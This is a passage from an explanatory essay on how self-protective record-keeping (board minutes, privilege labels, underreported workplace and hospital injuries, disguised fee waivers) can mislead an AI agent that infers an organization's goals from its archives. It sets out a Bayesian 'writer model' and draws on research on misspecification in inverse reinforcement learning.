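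PYMNTS also reported that Mehta criticized an initiative called "communicate with care", in which employees added lawyers to messages. In many of these emails, the lawyer's name may show only that the sender thought the subject was risky, so an agent that took them at face value might overestimate how much legal advice Google's staff needed. The sender may even have wanted only to keep the message confidential. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes a plaintiffs' filing that includes an admission by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he had marked emails privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential".

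Privilege labels can also determine what an agent reads. A company that gives an agent its email will probably hold back anything marked as privileged. If staff put that label on sensitive business discussions, the agent won't see them, and the company will look preoccupied with routine matters. An agent that does see the labeled emails may start copying a lawyer into every message about a competitor because people there do.

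Deleting chats does not by itself suggest that a company has something to hide, because a smaller archive costs less to store and exposes less data to theft. A company is legally required to keep relevant messages once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the dispute over Google's chats was largely about what Google did after that point. For a value learner, though, whether staff could choose which chats survived matters more than the reason for the deletion policy. When every chat is deleted after a month, the remaining ones are a fair sample of the past month, but when staff switch history off for awkward subjects, the remaining ones are a sample of what they didn't mind keeping.

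### What the law expects of minutes

Companies also have legal reasons to include certain topics in their minutes. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect a company's books and records before deciding whether to sue. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder pursue a case against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. The court relied partly on board minutes that showed no regular discussion of food safety. Since that decision, lawyers who review minutes have had a reason to check that they mention the company's main risks.

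Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The law now lists what shareholders can normally see, mainly founding documents, minutes, materials the board received, and some other formal records. The list doesn't include ordinary emails, which courts had previously ordered companies to hand over in some cases where the formal records left gaps. A court can still order a substitute if a company has no minutes. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

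A Delaware company with complete minutes therefore has a better chance of keeping its emails private at this stage, although plaintiffs can still obtain them through discovery once a lawsuit is under way. This gives boards a new reason to write fuller, more careful minutes. An agent comparing a company's minutes from 2024 and 2026 could find much more about risk in the later set, even if the directors were no more worried.

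AI note-takers create the opposite kind of record. These programs join a video call, transcribe it and write a summary, so an ordinary team meeting can now leave a record like the Fed's transcripts. US law firms commonly advise clients to assume that an opponent could obtain these transcripts in a lawsuit. They suggest keeping the programs out of board meetings and conversations with lawyers, checking the summaries for errors, and deleting transcripts on a fixed schedule unless a lawsuit is likely.

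A company that follows this advice will have word-for-word transcripts of its routine meetings and a few approved paragraphs about its most important ones. An agent that learned from both might conclude that the staff argue much more than the directors do. It should compare the board's minutes with those of other boards, and each team's transcripts with those of other teams.

### What a reader can still learn

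Approved minutes can still contain traces of disagreement. Tsang and Yang trained a language model on 3,950 examples of what a Fed official said at a meeting, each paired with that official's vote. The model learned what people tend to say before they vote no, and then scored everyone's remarks from 0 for strong support to 1 for substantial opposition. The scores showed considerable "hidden dissent" among members who voted yes. They rose when inflation went up or unemployment went down, which suggests that they measure real reservations about policy. Tsang and Yang also applied the model to the published minutes and found that financial markets reacted at once to the hidden dissent in them.

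Most boards could not copy this method directly, because they seldom record how each member voted and have far fewer meetings to learn from. Even at the Fed, a member who objected in private, spoke mildly and voted yes would get a low score.

The order in which people speak is useful evidence when it is recorded. Greenspan said little during the discussion of the economy but opened the discussion of policy with his own view, so members' remarks about the economy are better evidence of what they independently thought. For the same reason, an agent should give more weight to what staff say before their manager takes a position than to what they say afterward, and less weight to a newcomer's agreement than to a veteran's.

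Minutes usually list who attended, what was on the agenda and what the board put off, and lawyers have little reason to change these details. Suppose the school's board puts the front steps near the end of its agenda in November, December and January, and defers the item each time. In February the item comes first, the school's lawyer attends for that item only, and the board approves new handrails without recorded discussion. The minutes contain no explanation, but an agent can reasonably infer that something happened between January and February that made the steps a legal matter, and it could look for an accident report or a letter from a parent.

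The agent should also consider more ordinary explanations. The board may have deferred the item because it was waiting for a builder's quote, and the chair may have moved it to the top so that the lawyer could leave early. Three deferrals in a row mean little if the board puts off one item in three, but if it has put off only two other items in five years, they probably mean that somebody objected or that nobody wanted to decide.

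In email and chat, an abrupt move to a call can be a sign of caution. For example, after fourteen messages about a customer's refund, somebody writes "can you talk?", and the next message, two hours later, announces a decision. People often call because it is quicker, so the agent needs to know how often these colleagues do it on other topics. If they move 5% of their scheduling threads to a call but 40% of their threads about refunds to one customer, they are probably being careful about that customer. The difference would be stronger evidence if the refund threads were not longer or more complicated than the others.

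Length is a less reliable sign. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reports that the Fed's statement on interest rates shrank from 341 words in April 2026 to 132 in June, after Kevin Warsh took over as chair. Warsh thought markets had come to depend too much on the Fed's guidance, so he left out any hint about its next moves. An agent that used the statement's length to judge how many concerns the committee had would have wrongly concluded that it had few in June.

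## Reading incident, audit and inspection reports

Incident reports record what happened when a decision or a routine failed, while minutes mostly record what people decided. Suppose the caretaker checks the front steps at 7:40 and finds them dry. A blocked gutter then drips on them, the water freezes, and a parent slips at 8:50. A single honest report of the fall would show that one early inspection isn't enough when the gutter is blocked, which two hundred ordinary log entries could not. Most working rules have limits like this that nobody writes down, because on most days nobody runs into them. An agent learning the job may learn more from a report of the day the rule failed than from the rest of the log.

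It is also the most dangerous entry the caretaker could write, because it puts his name next to an injury and an admission that his precautions fell short. The head teacher may ask why he hadn't cleared the gutter, and the parent's lawyer would want the entry as evidence. If he writes nothing and the parent has only a bruise, probably nobody will ask about it. A clearer explanation of what went wrong would teach a learner more, but it would also expose the caretaker to more blame.

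### From an accident to the official log

Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, describe the path from a workplace accident to an official statistic as a series of filters, each letting through only some cases. They adapted the idea from an Australian model. The steps fall roughly into five groups: noticing the harm, deciding to report it, wording the report, getting it past a manager, and classifying it.

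Some harm goes unrecorded because nobody recognizes it. In one study that Azaroff and colleagues cite, researchers read the charts of 67 asthma patients in Massachusetts and judged that 14 had work-related asthma. Doctors had asked only two of the 14 about their jobs and had noted work-related symptoms in none.

Many workers who do recognize an injury don't report it. Another study surveyed 98 employees at several industrial sites. More than 85% had a work-related injury or illness, and 30% had lost time or faced restrictions at work because of one, but fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem. The workers feared discipline or a reputation for complaining, and their company aimed for no reported injuries and rewarded low numbers. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that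 the share of workers who had not reported an injury or illness ranged from 20% to 91%. The range is wide partly because the studies asked about different things. The 91% figure is the share of nursing home workers with back pain who had not claimed compensation, and the 20% figure is the share of apprentice carpenters who had not told management about an injury.

Employers may describe the source of an injury, and the event that led to it, in ways that protect the business from liability, and this wording can hide what needs to be fixed. "Worker slipped" and "worker slipped on oil from the leaking press" can both be true, but only the second would lead anyone to repair the press.

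Managers who review injury reports often have a stake in how many injuries are recorded. In 1987 the US National Academy of Sciences found serious and willful underreporting at several of the country's largest corporations, partly because low injury rates improved supervisors' evaluations. At a factory that made baseball caps, managers kept the count down by adding new injuries to the reports of old ones.

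Finally, an employer can keep an injury out of the official log by treating it on site and classifying the treatment as first aid. In 1997 regulators cited a plastics factory where the human resources manager logged only injuries that required hospitalization, cost more than $200 to treat, or led to three doctor's appointments. Even honest classification can greatly change how serious a problem looks. At an aircraft engine plant, 27% of the workforce visited the clinic for lower back pain in one year, but only 2.3% lost work time because of it, so a log of lost time would make back pain look like a minor problem.

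The losses multiply. If *p*₁ is the share of cases that pass the first filter, *p*₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then

share of cases in the file = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

When each filter lets through 70%, only 17% of cases reach the file. A reader who knew that could roughly estimate the true number by multiplying the count by six. The bigger difficulty is that some kinds of harm pass more easily than others. Suppose falls pass each filter 90% of the time and blood clots 50% of the time. Then 59% of the falls and 3% of the clots reach the file, and a hospital that had equal numbers of both appears to have had 19 times as many falls as clots. This is *selective omission*, where a record's absence depends on what it would have contained.

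### How much patient harm hospitals record

Most studies of missing reports have to ask people what they left out. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) could instead look for the harm itself in patients' medical records. Its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), began with a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians then reviewed 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each event.

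In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients from ten years later.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780, discharged October 2008 | 770, discharged October 2018 |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
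| Unclear | None | 16% |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or any other surveillance system |

Hospitals knew about more of the harm in the second study, but the two capture rates measure different things. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often found the captured events in 2018 by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the improvement may therefore come from methods that don't depend on staff volunteering reports, so it is weak evidence that staff became more willing to write them.

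Hospitals do not fit the filter model's prediction that the cases which reach the record will be the more severe ones. In the 2012 study, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. In the 2025 study, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Whether staff think of an event as something to report seems to matter more than its severity. In the 2012 sample, they had reported every fall but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals often make falls a focus of their safety work, while an infection develops over days and can look like part of the illness. So a reader can't assume that an incomplete hospital file still includes the worst cases.

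In the first study, hospital administrators told HHS OIG that staff probably had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. In the second study, hospitals explained 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, and 20% as hard to distinguish from the patient's disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death.

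Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what to count. The inspectors included harm that nobody could have prevented, and their physicians judged that better care would have avoided only 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample. A nurse who doesn't report an expected side effect may have nothing to hide. But these explanations come from administrators, who could be blamed themselves. It is safer for them to tell a federal inspector that staff did not see an event as harm than that staff were afraid to report it. HHS OIG acknowledges that hospitals may also have withheld some reports from the first study because of possible liability, in which case the true capture rate was above 14%.

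Even fewer events reach readers outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) followed the 94 captured events from the second study. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to outside authorities, and the hospitals could confirm reporting only five. One of the other ten was the death of a patient who had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. In another case, staff did not report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven more events to outside bodies, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organizations, which the study could not see.

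### Silence from fear and from futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four had at some point not told their boss about a problem they considered important. The most common subject was the performance of a colleague or boss, followed closely by problems with how the organization worked. A man at a nonprofit said that when there were holes in the research process, "we generally don't say anything to the directors". An agent reading the nonprofit's project reports would not find those holes.

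The most common reason for silence was fear of getting a bad name and damaging valued relationships. Milliken and colleagues recruited their interviewees from part-time MBA classes and told them the subject beforehand, so 34 out of 40 is not a reliable estimate for employees in general. But most of the interviewees had decent jobs and were studying to get better ones, so the figure still suggests that silence is common among people who are doing reasonably well at work.

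Fear is only one explanation. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) argues that the hospitals' explanations sound more like futility, the belief that a report is safe to write but will change nothing. Of 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. Staff who see this have little reason to fill in another form. This is an interpretation, because HHS OIG did not ask staff whether they had given up on reporting. It agrees with a research summary by SIOP, the American society for workplace psychologists, which cites evidence that apathy may be more common than fear.

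The difference matters because it affects what goes unreported. Frightened staff will mostly leave out problems that would embarrass somebody powerful. Staff who have given up will leave out whatever the organization never fixes, and a reader could easily mistake their silence for acceptance. Dated reports and repair records may help distinguish the two. If reports about a broken lift stop the week after a manager reprimands the person who complained, fear is the likelier cause. If they stop after nine complaints and no repair, people have probably given up on getting it fixed.

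### Why few reports do not mean a safe process

Wards or factories that report the fewest incidents are sometimes the safest, but a low count can also mean that people aren't reporting incidents. Ranking sites by their counts can therefore pick the wrong ones to learn from. Official US injury rates fell sharply in the 1990s, and Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that part of the fall was probably due to underreporting. Jobs had become less secure, wages had fallen, and more workers were immigrants who could not risk a complaint, so fewer people reported their injuries.

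Deaths are harder to leave out of a log than sprains, so they provide a rough check on injury counts. American companies with fewer than 50 employees report relatively few injuries, and Azaroff and colleagues describe a dispute about why. Some researchers attribute this to lax record keeping and point out that smaller companies have higher death rates. Others have found that small workplaces are generally less hazardous. Whoever is right, an unusually high ratio of deaths to minor injuries is a reason to distrust the count of minor injuries.

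A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed found the data from their systems hard to interpret, for instance because more reports of one kind could mean either more harm or better reporting. If an agent recommends the ward with the fewest reports as a model for the others, it gives everyone a new reason not to report incidents. A drop in reports the next year would then make the advice appear to have worked.

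### Why reports so often blame individuals

Administrators in the 2012 study said that staff tended to equate incident reports with errors. If a patient came to harm without a visible mistake, staff often saw nothing to report. The file therefore contains too few cases where everyone followed the procedure and the patient still came to harm. An agent that searched it for the causes of harm would find that somebody had nearly always done something wrong, because many of the cases were reported for that reason.

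The investigation can narrow the cause further. Lean Blog describes a hospital laboratory that lost three tissue specimens in one day. The first analysis concluded that the technologist needed retraining. The laboratory's director did not accept this, went to look at the work, and found too few staff, an artificial deadline, and no standard way for the team to tell others it was shorthanded. If the director had accepted the first analysis, the archive would now attribute the loss to a careless technologist and record a completed training course.

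Retraining may be the right conclusion, but it also suits whoever set the deadline and makes the file easy to close. An agent can check whether the same failure recurs with different people. If three technologists lose specimens over two years, each is retrained, and every loss happens on a short-staffed shift, the hospital should look at its staffing.

### The Challenger reviews

The problems described so far arise mostly because somebody left something out, failed to notice it or chose a convenient explanation. Reports can also follow every rule and say what their authors sincerely believe while the risk those authors accept keeps rising. The best-known example is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart soon after takeoff, killing its crew of seven.

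After reading the original documents on the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the official commission had misread how NASA's managers made decisions because it did not understand the language they used, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had a clear procedure and had followed it consistently. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. The commission's report described pressure to launch, broken rules, and managers who kept flying despite known flaws. That account seemed to fit what Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers break rules because they expect to gain more than they lose.

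Vaughan worried that hindsight would distort interviews after such a public disaster. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she spent years on engineering drawings and documents from the flight readiness reviews before interviewing the staff. These reviews were NASA's formal process for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to launch.

The documents showed a gradual change that she named the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers had known about O-ring problems since the late 1970s. When a shuttle returned safely with more seal damage than they had expected, the engineers studied the damage and reviewers accepted it as an understood and tolerable risk. That level of damage became the baseline for the next review. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* notes that NASA followed every prescribed procedure throughout.

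The same thing could happen on the school's front steps. Suppose the rule is to close them when ice covers more than 5% of the surface. One morning it covers 10%, the caretaker puts down grit, nobody falls, and the report describes 10% as manageable. The next winter the head teacher accepts 20%, because 10% caused no trouble, and later 40%. Each report is accurate and cites the one before. A reader who compares each decision only with the previous one sees a few small, well-documented exceptions, and has to go back to the original rule to see that the school now accepts eight times as much ice. An agent that uses past decisions as precedent could loosen the rule in the same way by itself, and much faster.

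Whether the people at NASA were protecting themselves is debatable. According to a summary of Vaughan's account by Psych Safety, a guide to research on speaking up at work, nobody knowingly gambled with lives. If so, asking who could punish the authors and what else they could safely have written would not have uncovered the problem, because they believed what they wrote. The commission suspected the managers and still misread the records. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), an online summary of Vaughan's book from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives more weight to secrecy within teams and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results, which is closer to protective writing. Not everyone was calm about launching. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, McDonald, the rocket maker's senior representative at the launch site, supported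 a recommendation not to launch. He later told the commission about the conference call the night before the launch, in which NASA and the company had argued about the recommendation.

Self-protection and drifting standards should look different in an archive. People who are protecting themselves tend to sound more worried in private messages than in official reports. When a whole group's standard has moved, most of its private messages will be as calm as its reports, and there may be no evasive phrases. In that case, an agent should look up the original limit and list every decision that changed it, along with the evidence for each change. "It was fine last time" is weak evidence when failure would be rare but catastrophic. If a practice has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time, there is about a two-thirds chance that it will be used 20 times in a row without one.

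### Arranging work to leave an audit trail

An audit trail is the chain of records linking a reported result to the work behind it. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why organizations keep expanding these trails when their own staff complain that the accounts distort the work. He argues that besides checking existing work, audits lead organizations to set up controls and reporting structures so that somebody can inspect them. People who prepare the accounts year after year come to treat them as the facts about performance, even when they know what the accounts leave out, and begin to produce more of them than anyone requires.

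Power mentions British universities, which have to report on the social and economic impact of their research. A hypothetical historian at one of them advises both a museum and a prison reading group. The museum can supply a letter with visitor numbers, but the reading group has only its members' opinions of the book. After one round of reporting, the historian spends more time at the museum. The need for evidence has changed the historian's work, so a reader who inferred from the file of evidence that the historian cared more about museums would be mistaken, even though every document in it is accurate.

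Power does not think this is always harmful. Aims that nobody measures are easy to neglect, and an account can make an organization take such an aim seriously. He quotes the argument that the cost of a patient's care was only an idea among economists until accountants gave hospitals a way to calculate it. His model is a theory built on earlier research, so it explains how audit trails can grow but does not measure how often they distort the work.

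The first hospital study suggests that required records can fall far short of their purpose. Medicare requires hospitals to track harm to patients and analyze its causes. All 189 hospitals that replied had an incident reporting system, and 98% of them had Medicare's approval through a private accreditor, yet their systems missed 86% of the harm. The accreditors told HHS OIG that they focus on how hospitals use incident reports and would not normally investigate how hospitals collect them unless they saw signs of a problem. A hospital could therefore pass by carefully analyzing the few reports it had. An agent reading a clean inspection report needs to find out what the inspectors examined. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritize the requirement to track and analyze harm, but it lists the recommendation as closed that November without implementation.

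In an archive like this, paperwork can look like what keeps people safe. An incident leads to a report, then a revised form, then a closed case. If asked to make the school's steps safer, an agent trained on such records may propose a second log entry at 8:40. That could work if the caretaker has to walk to the steps to complete it, because he would see that water from the gutter had frozen there. But if he can write the entry at his desk, or the agent can fill it in for him, it won't make the steps safer.

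## Inferring goals when writers had reasons to distort

An agent that learns from tickets, minutes or incident reports must assume something about how events and aims shape what people write. This assumption is its *writer model*. Even an agent that takes every record at face value has one, because it assumes that people write down what happened. Writing the assumption as a formula lets us calculate how far a wrong one can mislead the agent, and which errors more records will never fix.

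### A model of the writer

Suppose something happens at work and an employee chooses what to write about it. The model says how likely they are to choose each possible record:

P(*r* | *e*, *g*) ∝ exp(*b*[*V*(*r*) − *k* × *X*(*r*)])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the learner calculates the right-hand side for every record the employee could have written, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

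| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *e* | The event, such as a missed inspection |
| *g* | The organization's aim |
| *r* | A record the writer could choose, including no record at all |
| *V*(*r*) | Information value, or how much *r* tells its intended reader about the event |
| *X*(*r*) | Exposure, or the harm the writer can expect if someone with power over them later reads *r* |
| *k* | How much the writer cares about exposure compared with information |
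| *b* | How consistently the writer picks the record that scores best |

The risk a writer faces depends on the organization's aims, because those aims affect what it punishes. The risk also depends on the event being recorded, because a false entry is riskier when somebody could check it.

Suppose the caretaker oversleeps one morning and reaches the school steps at nine. He can log this or write his usual line about 7:40. The true entry has an information value of 2 and an exposure of 3. The usual line has an information value of 0 and an exposure of 0.5, since somebody may have seen him arrive late. With *b* = 1, he writes the true entry 88% of the time if *k* is 0, 38% if *k* is 1, and 5% if *k* is 2. Raising *b* makes him choose his preferred entry more consistently without changing which one he prefers. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 10, he writes the true entry less than 1% of the time.

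A naive learner sets *k* to 0. It assumes that the caretaker is trying to inform his readers and occasionally makes mistakes, so it treats the usual line as good evidence that he inspected the steps.

To learn the organization's aim, the agent runs the model backward with Bayes' rule:

P(*g* | *r*) ∝ P(*g*) × Σₑ P(*e* | *g*) × P(*r* | *e*, *g*)

P(*g*) is how plausible the agent found the aim before reading anything. The sum Σₑ runs over every event that might have happened. For each event, the agent multiplies its probability under that aim by the probability that a writer would then produce this record.

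Psychologists already use models of this form. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, test language models against one in which a speaker chooses words by the same exponential rule. The speaker's utility is λ times the listener's gain plus (1 − λ) times the speaker's own gain, where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) gives an everyday version, in which somebody asks how their cake tasted and the answer can be accurate or kind. Protective records add a complication, because the writer often fears one reader and wants to help another. The caretaker may not want to mislead the colleague who covers for him on Fridays, but both the colleague and the parent's lawyer can read the log.

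*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the writer model a learner assumes and how people write. Setting *k* to 0 for a frightened author is one example.

### Ten records that say "policy followed"

A water company charges customers $25 for paying late, and clerks handle requests to waive the fee. An agent taking over this job has to find out whether the company wants clerks to charge the fee whenever the policy says so (strict aims) or to use their judgment (discretionary aims). Both seem equally likely at first. The agent then reads ten case notes, all marked "policy followed".

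The agent assumes that under strict aims, clerks would write this in 95% of cases. Under discretionary aims, it expects them to make an exception in 60% of cases and to say so, which leaves 40%. Each note therefore multiplies the odds in favor of strict aims by 0.95/0.40, and ten notes bring them to

(0.95 / 0.40)¹⁰ ≈ 5,700 to 1.

But suppose an auditor questions every exception, and the clerks have learned to disguise five out of six. Under discretionary aims, they would then write "policy followed" in 90% of cases, made up of the 40% where they did follow it and another 50% where they didn't. The odds after ten notes are

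(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 to 1.

An agent that assumes the clerks were candid will conclude that it knows what the organization wants, while one that assumes they were afraid will learn almost nothing from the same notes.

The possibility that the clerks are afraid matters even if the agent thinks it unlikely. If the agent allows a 1% chance that they all are, the odds after ten notes fall from 5,700 to 1 to about 170 to 1. A 10% chance lowers them to 17 to 1, and a 50% chance to 3.4 to 1. Candid clerks with discretion would almost never write ten such notes in a row, but fearful clerks with discretion would do so about a third of the time, so even a small chance of fear accounts for most of the remaining doubt. After that, each extra note raises the odds by only about 6%.

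### Correcting a waiver rate

The agent next tries to work out how often the clerks waive the fee. In one year, 1,000 customers asked for a hardship waiver. The clerks granted 300 requests and refused the rest. They recorded only 60 of the 300 as hardship waivers and coded the other 240 as "billing error", a code that lets them cancel a fee without a supervisor's approval. Another 160 cancelled fees have the same code because the bill really was wrong.

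The file therefore shows 60 hardship waivers and 700 refusals, a waiver rate of 7.9%, but the true rate is 30%.

The damage comes from which cases are missing, more than from how many. If the clerks had lost four files in five at random, about 60 waivers and 140 refusals would remain, and the rate would still be 30%. This is why selective omission is so much worse than ordinary carelessness. The general relation is

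recorded odds of a waiver = true odds × (*s*₁ / *s*₀)

where *s*₁ is the share of waivers that clerks record as waivers and *s*₀ is the share of refusals they record as refusals. Here the true odds are 300 to 700, *s*₁ is 0.2 and *s*₀ is 1, so the recorded odds are 60 to 700.

An audit can correct this. Somebody picks 50 of the 400 "billing error" cases at random, checks each against better evidence than the code itself, and finds that 30 were disguised waivers. If the same share holds for all 400, there were 240 disguised waivers, which gives

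(60 + 240) / (760 + 240) = 30%.

A sample of 50 can be off by chance, so the 95% range for the share is about 46% to 74%. That means between 186 and 294 disguised waivers and a waiver rate of roughly 26% to 34%. Checking the 50 cases revealed a problem that 10,000 more unchecked cases would have missed, since they would have shown about 7.9% again.

The correction still assumes that clerks didn't also hide waivers under a code that nobody audited. If they did, the estimate will be too low. And 30% is only how often they waived the fee; the audit doesn't show why they disguised the waivers. Managers may have been likely to forbid them, or may have been happy to keep customers but not wanted the exceptions in writing. An agent should probably behave quite differently in each case.

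### Why the archive can't show how afraid its authors were

A recorded waiver rate of 7.9% is consistent with clerks who waive 7.9% of fees and record every waiver, clerks who waive 30% and record one waiver in five, or clerks who waive 63% and record one in twenty. The agent can't tell which is true by reading more of the same file, because all three would produce the same records.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result of this kind. They consider a learner that is given exactly what a person would do in every situation and must infer the person's goals. The learner has to split the behavior into a *reward function*, which measures how good each outcome is for the person, and a *planner*, which turns those preferences into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.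 They show that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that it doesn't help here. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
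- The person wants exactly the actions they take, and takes them.
- The person wants the opposite of those actions, and always does what they like least.

For any reasonable account of what a person wants, there is another of about the same complexity that reverses both the preferences and the planner. In the water company's case, clerks who faithfully serve a strict company could leave the same notes as clerks who systematically work against a lenient one.

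Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, a learner can't rule out losing at least half as much as it would from the worst possible mistake. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which observation alone can't supply. People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about who is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

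The theorem allows for any planner, however strange, while the writer model allows only people who weigh information against exposure. Within that narrower model, the agent can sometimes estimate *k*. For two possible records *r*₁ and *r*₂,

log[P(*r*₁) / P(*r*₂)] = *b*[*V*(*r*₁) − *V*(*r*₂)] − *bk*[*X*(*r*₁) − *X*(*r*₂)].

If the gap in exposure between the two records grows by one unit and nothing else changes, the left-hand side falls by *b* × *k*. The Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish its transcripts was useful to researchers because it suddenly raised the exposure that came with speaking frankly. But the agent has to establish that exposure changed, by roughly how much, and that the work stayed the same. An archive may include the date of a new audit rule, but it won't show how much the rule frightened the clerks.

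### How wrong a writer model can be

If no writer model can be exactly right, the agent needs to know whether a nearly right one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from actions. In their setup, people turn their true preferences *R*\* into behavior by some rule *h*. The learner assumes a different rule *f* and infers preferences *R*′ that would produce the same behavior under *f*, so that *f*(*R*′) = *h*(*R*\*). Skalse and Abate measure how far *R*′ is from *R*\* on a scale from 0, where the two rank every course of action identically, to 1, where they are opposites.

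Their main results show that, for a very wide class of rules, including the exponential kind in the writer model, the error in the inferred preferences can be large however slightly *f* and *h* differ. For example, suppose a clerk who mildly favors waivers picks a certain phrase 50.5% of the time, and one who mildly opposes them picks it 49.5%. A learner whose model is off by one percentage point can mistake one clerk for the other.

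Mistakes in some assumptions distort the inferred preferences much more than mistakes in others. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the error can reach about 0.5, which means the inferred preferences are nearly unrelated to the real ones. Their theorem covers decisions that unfold over many steps, so it doesn't apply directly to a clerk choosing one phrase, but it still gives reason for caution because exposure is a future harm and people differ in how far ahead they worry. In their framework, a wrong value of *b* does no lasting harm, because it stretches or shrinks the inferred preferences without reordering them. With only ten notes to go on, it could still make an agent too confident. A wrong *k* can reverse the order, as it did for the caretaker, whose inferred preference was for the true entry when *k* was 0 and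 for the usual line when *k* was 1.

These theorems limit what a learner can guarantee, but typical errors may be much smaller than the worst case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments from 2021 that found large errors when the assumed model of behavior was wrong, but smaller errors as the model improved. So a rough estimate of *k* is probably worth having, even though nobody can guarantee it is close enough.

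### Options the writer never had

The learner has to know which records the employee could have written, because it turns each record's score into a probability by dividing by a total over all of them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the learner gets this list wrong. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its packaging is flashy and they never notice the cheaper, bigger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

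The water company's software might cause the same error even if nobody is afraid. If the menu has no code for a discretionary waiver, a clerk who grants one has to choose something else, and "billing error" may be the closest. An agent that assumes the menu had a code for waivers will conclude that the bill was wrong. An option can also be on the menu but unavailable in practice. In the writer model, writers almost never choose a record with enormous exposure whenever *k* is above 0, so an agent that ignores exposure will keep assuming they had choices they did not really have.

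Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots on small grids containing a goal and some lava, where the robot had to infer how much the person disliked lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot thought were available to the person. When these differed, the robot's mistake was usually too small to change what it did. The robot tended to be overconfident when its list of routes was too short but included the best one, and underconfident when the list was too long. They proved that these two errors cancel on average if they are equally likely and the person would have picked the same route from either list.

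The worst results came when each list contained routes the other lacked and the best route was only on the robot's list. The robot could then conclude the opposite of the truth, because the person seemed to have rejected a route they had never been able to choose. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed the person could have avoided the lava by stopping somewhere else, so it badly misjudged what they wanted.

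Agents reading an archive probably make these mistakes mostly in one direction, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out. An outsider can see from the menu, the policy and the form what staff could officially have written, but can't easily see what would have got them into trouble.

### Learning from people whose goals are known

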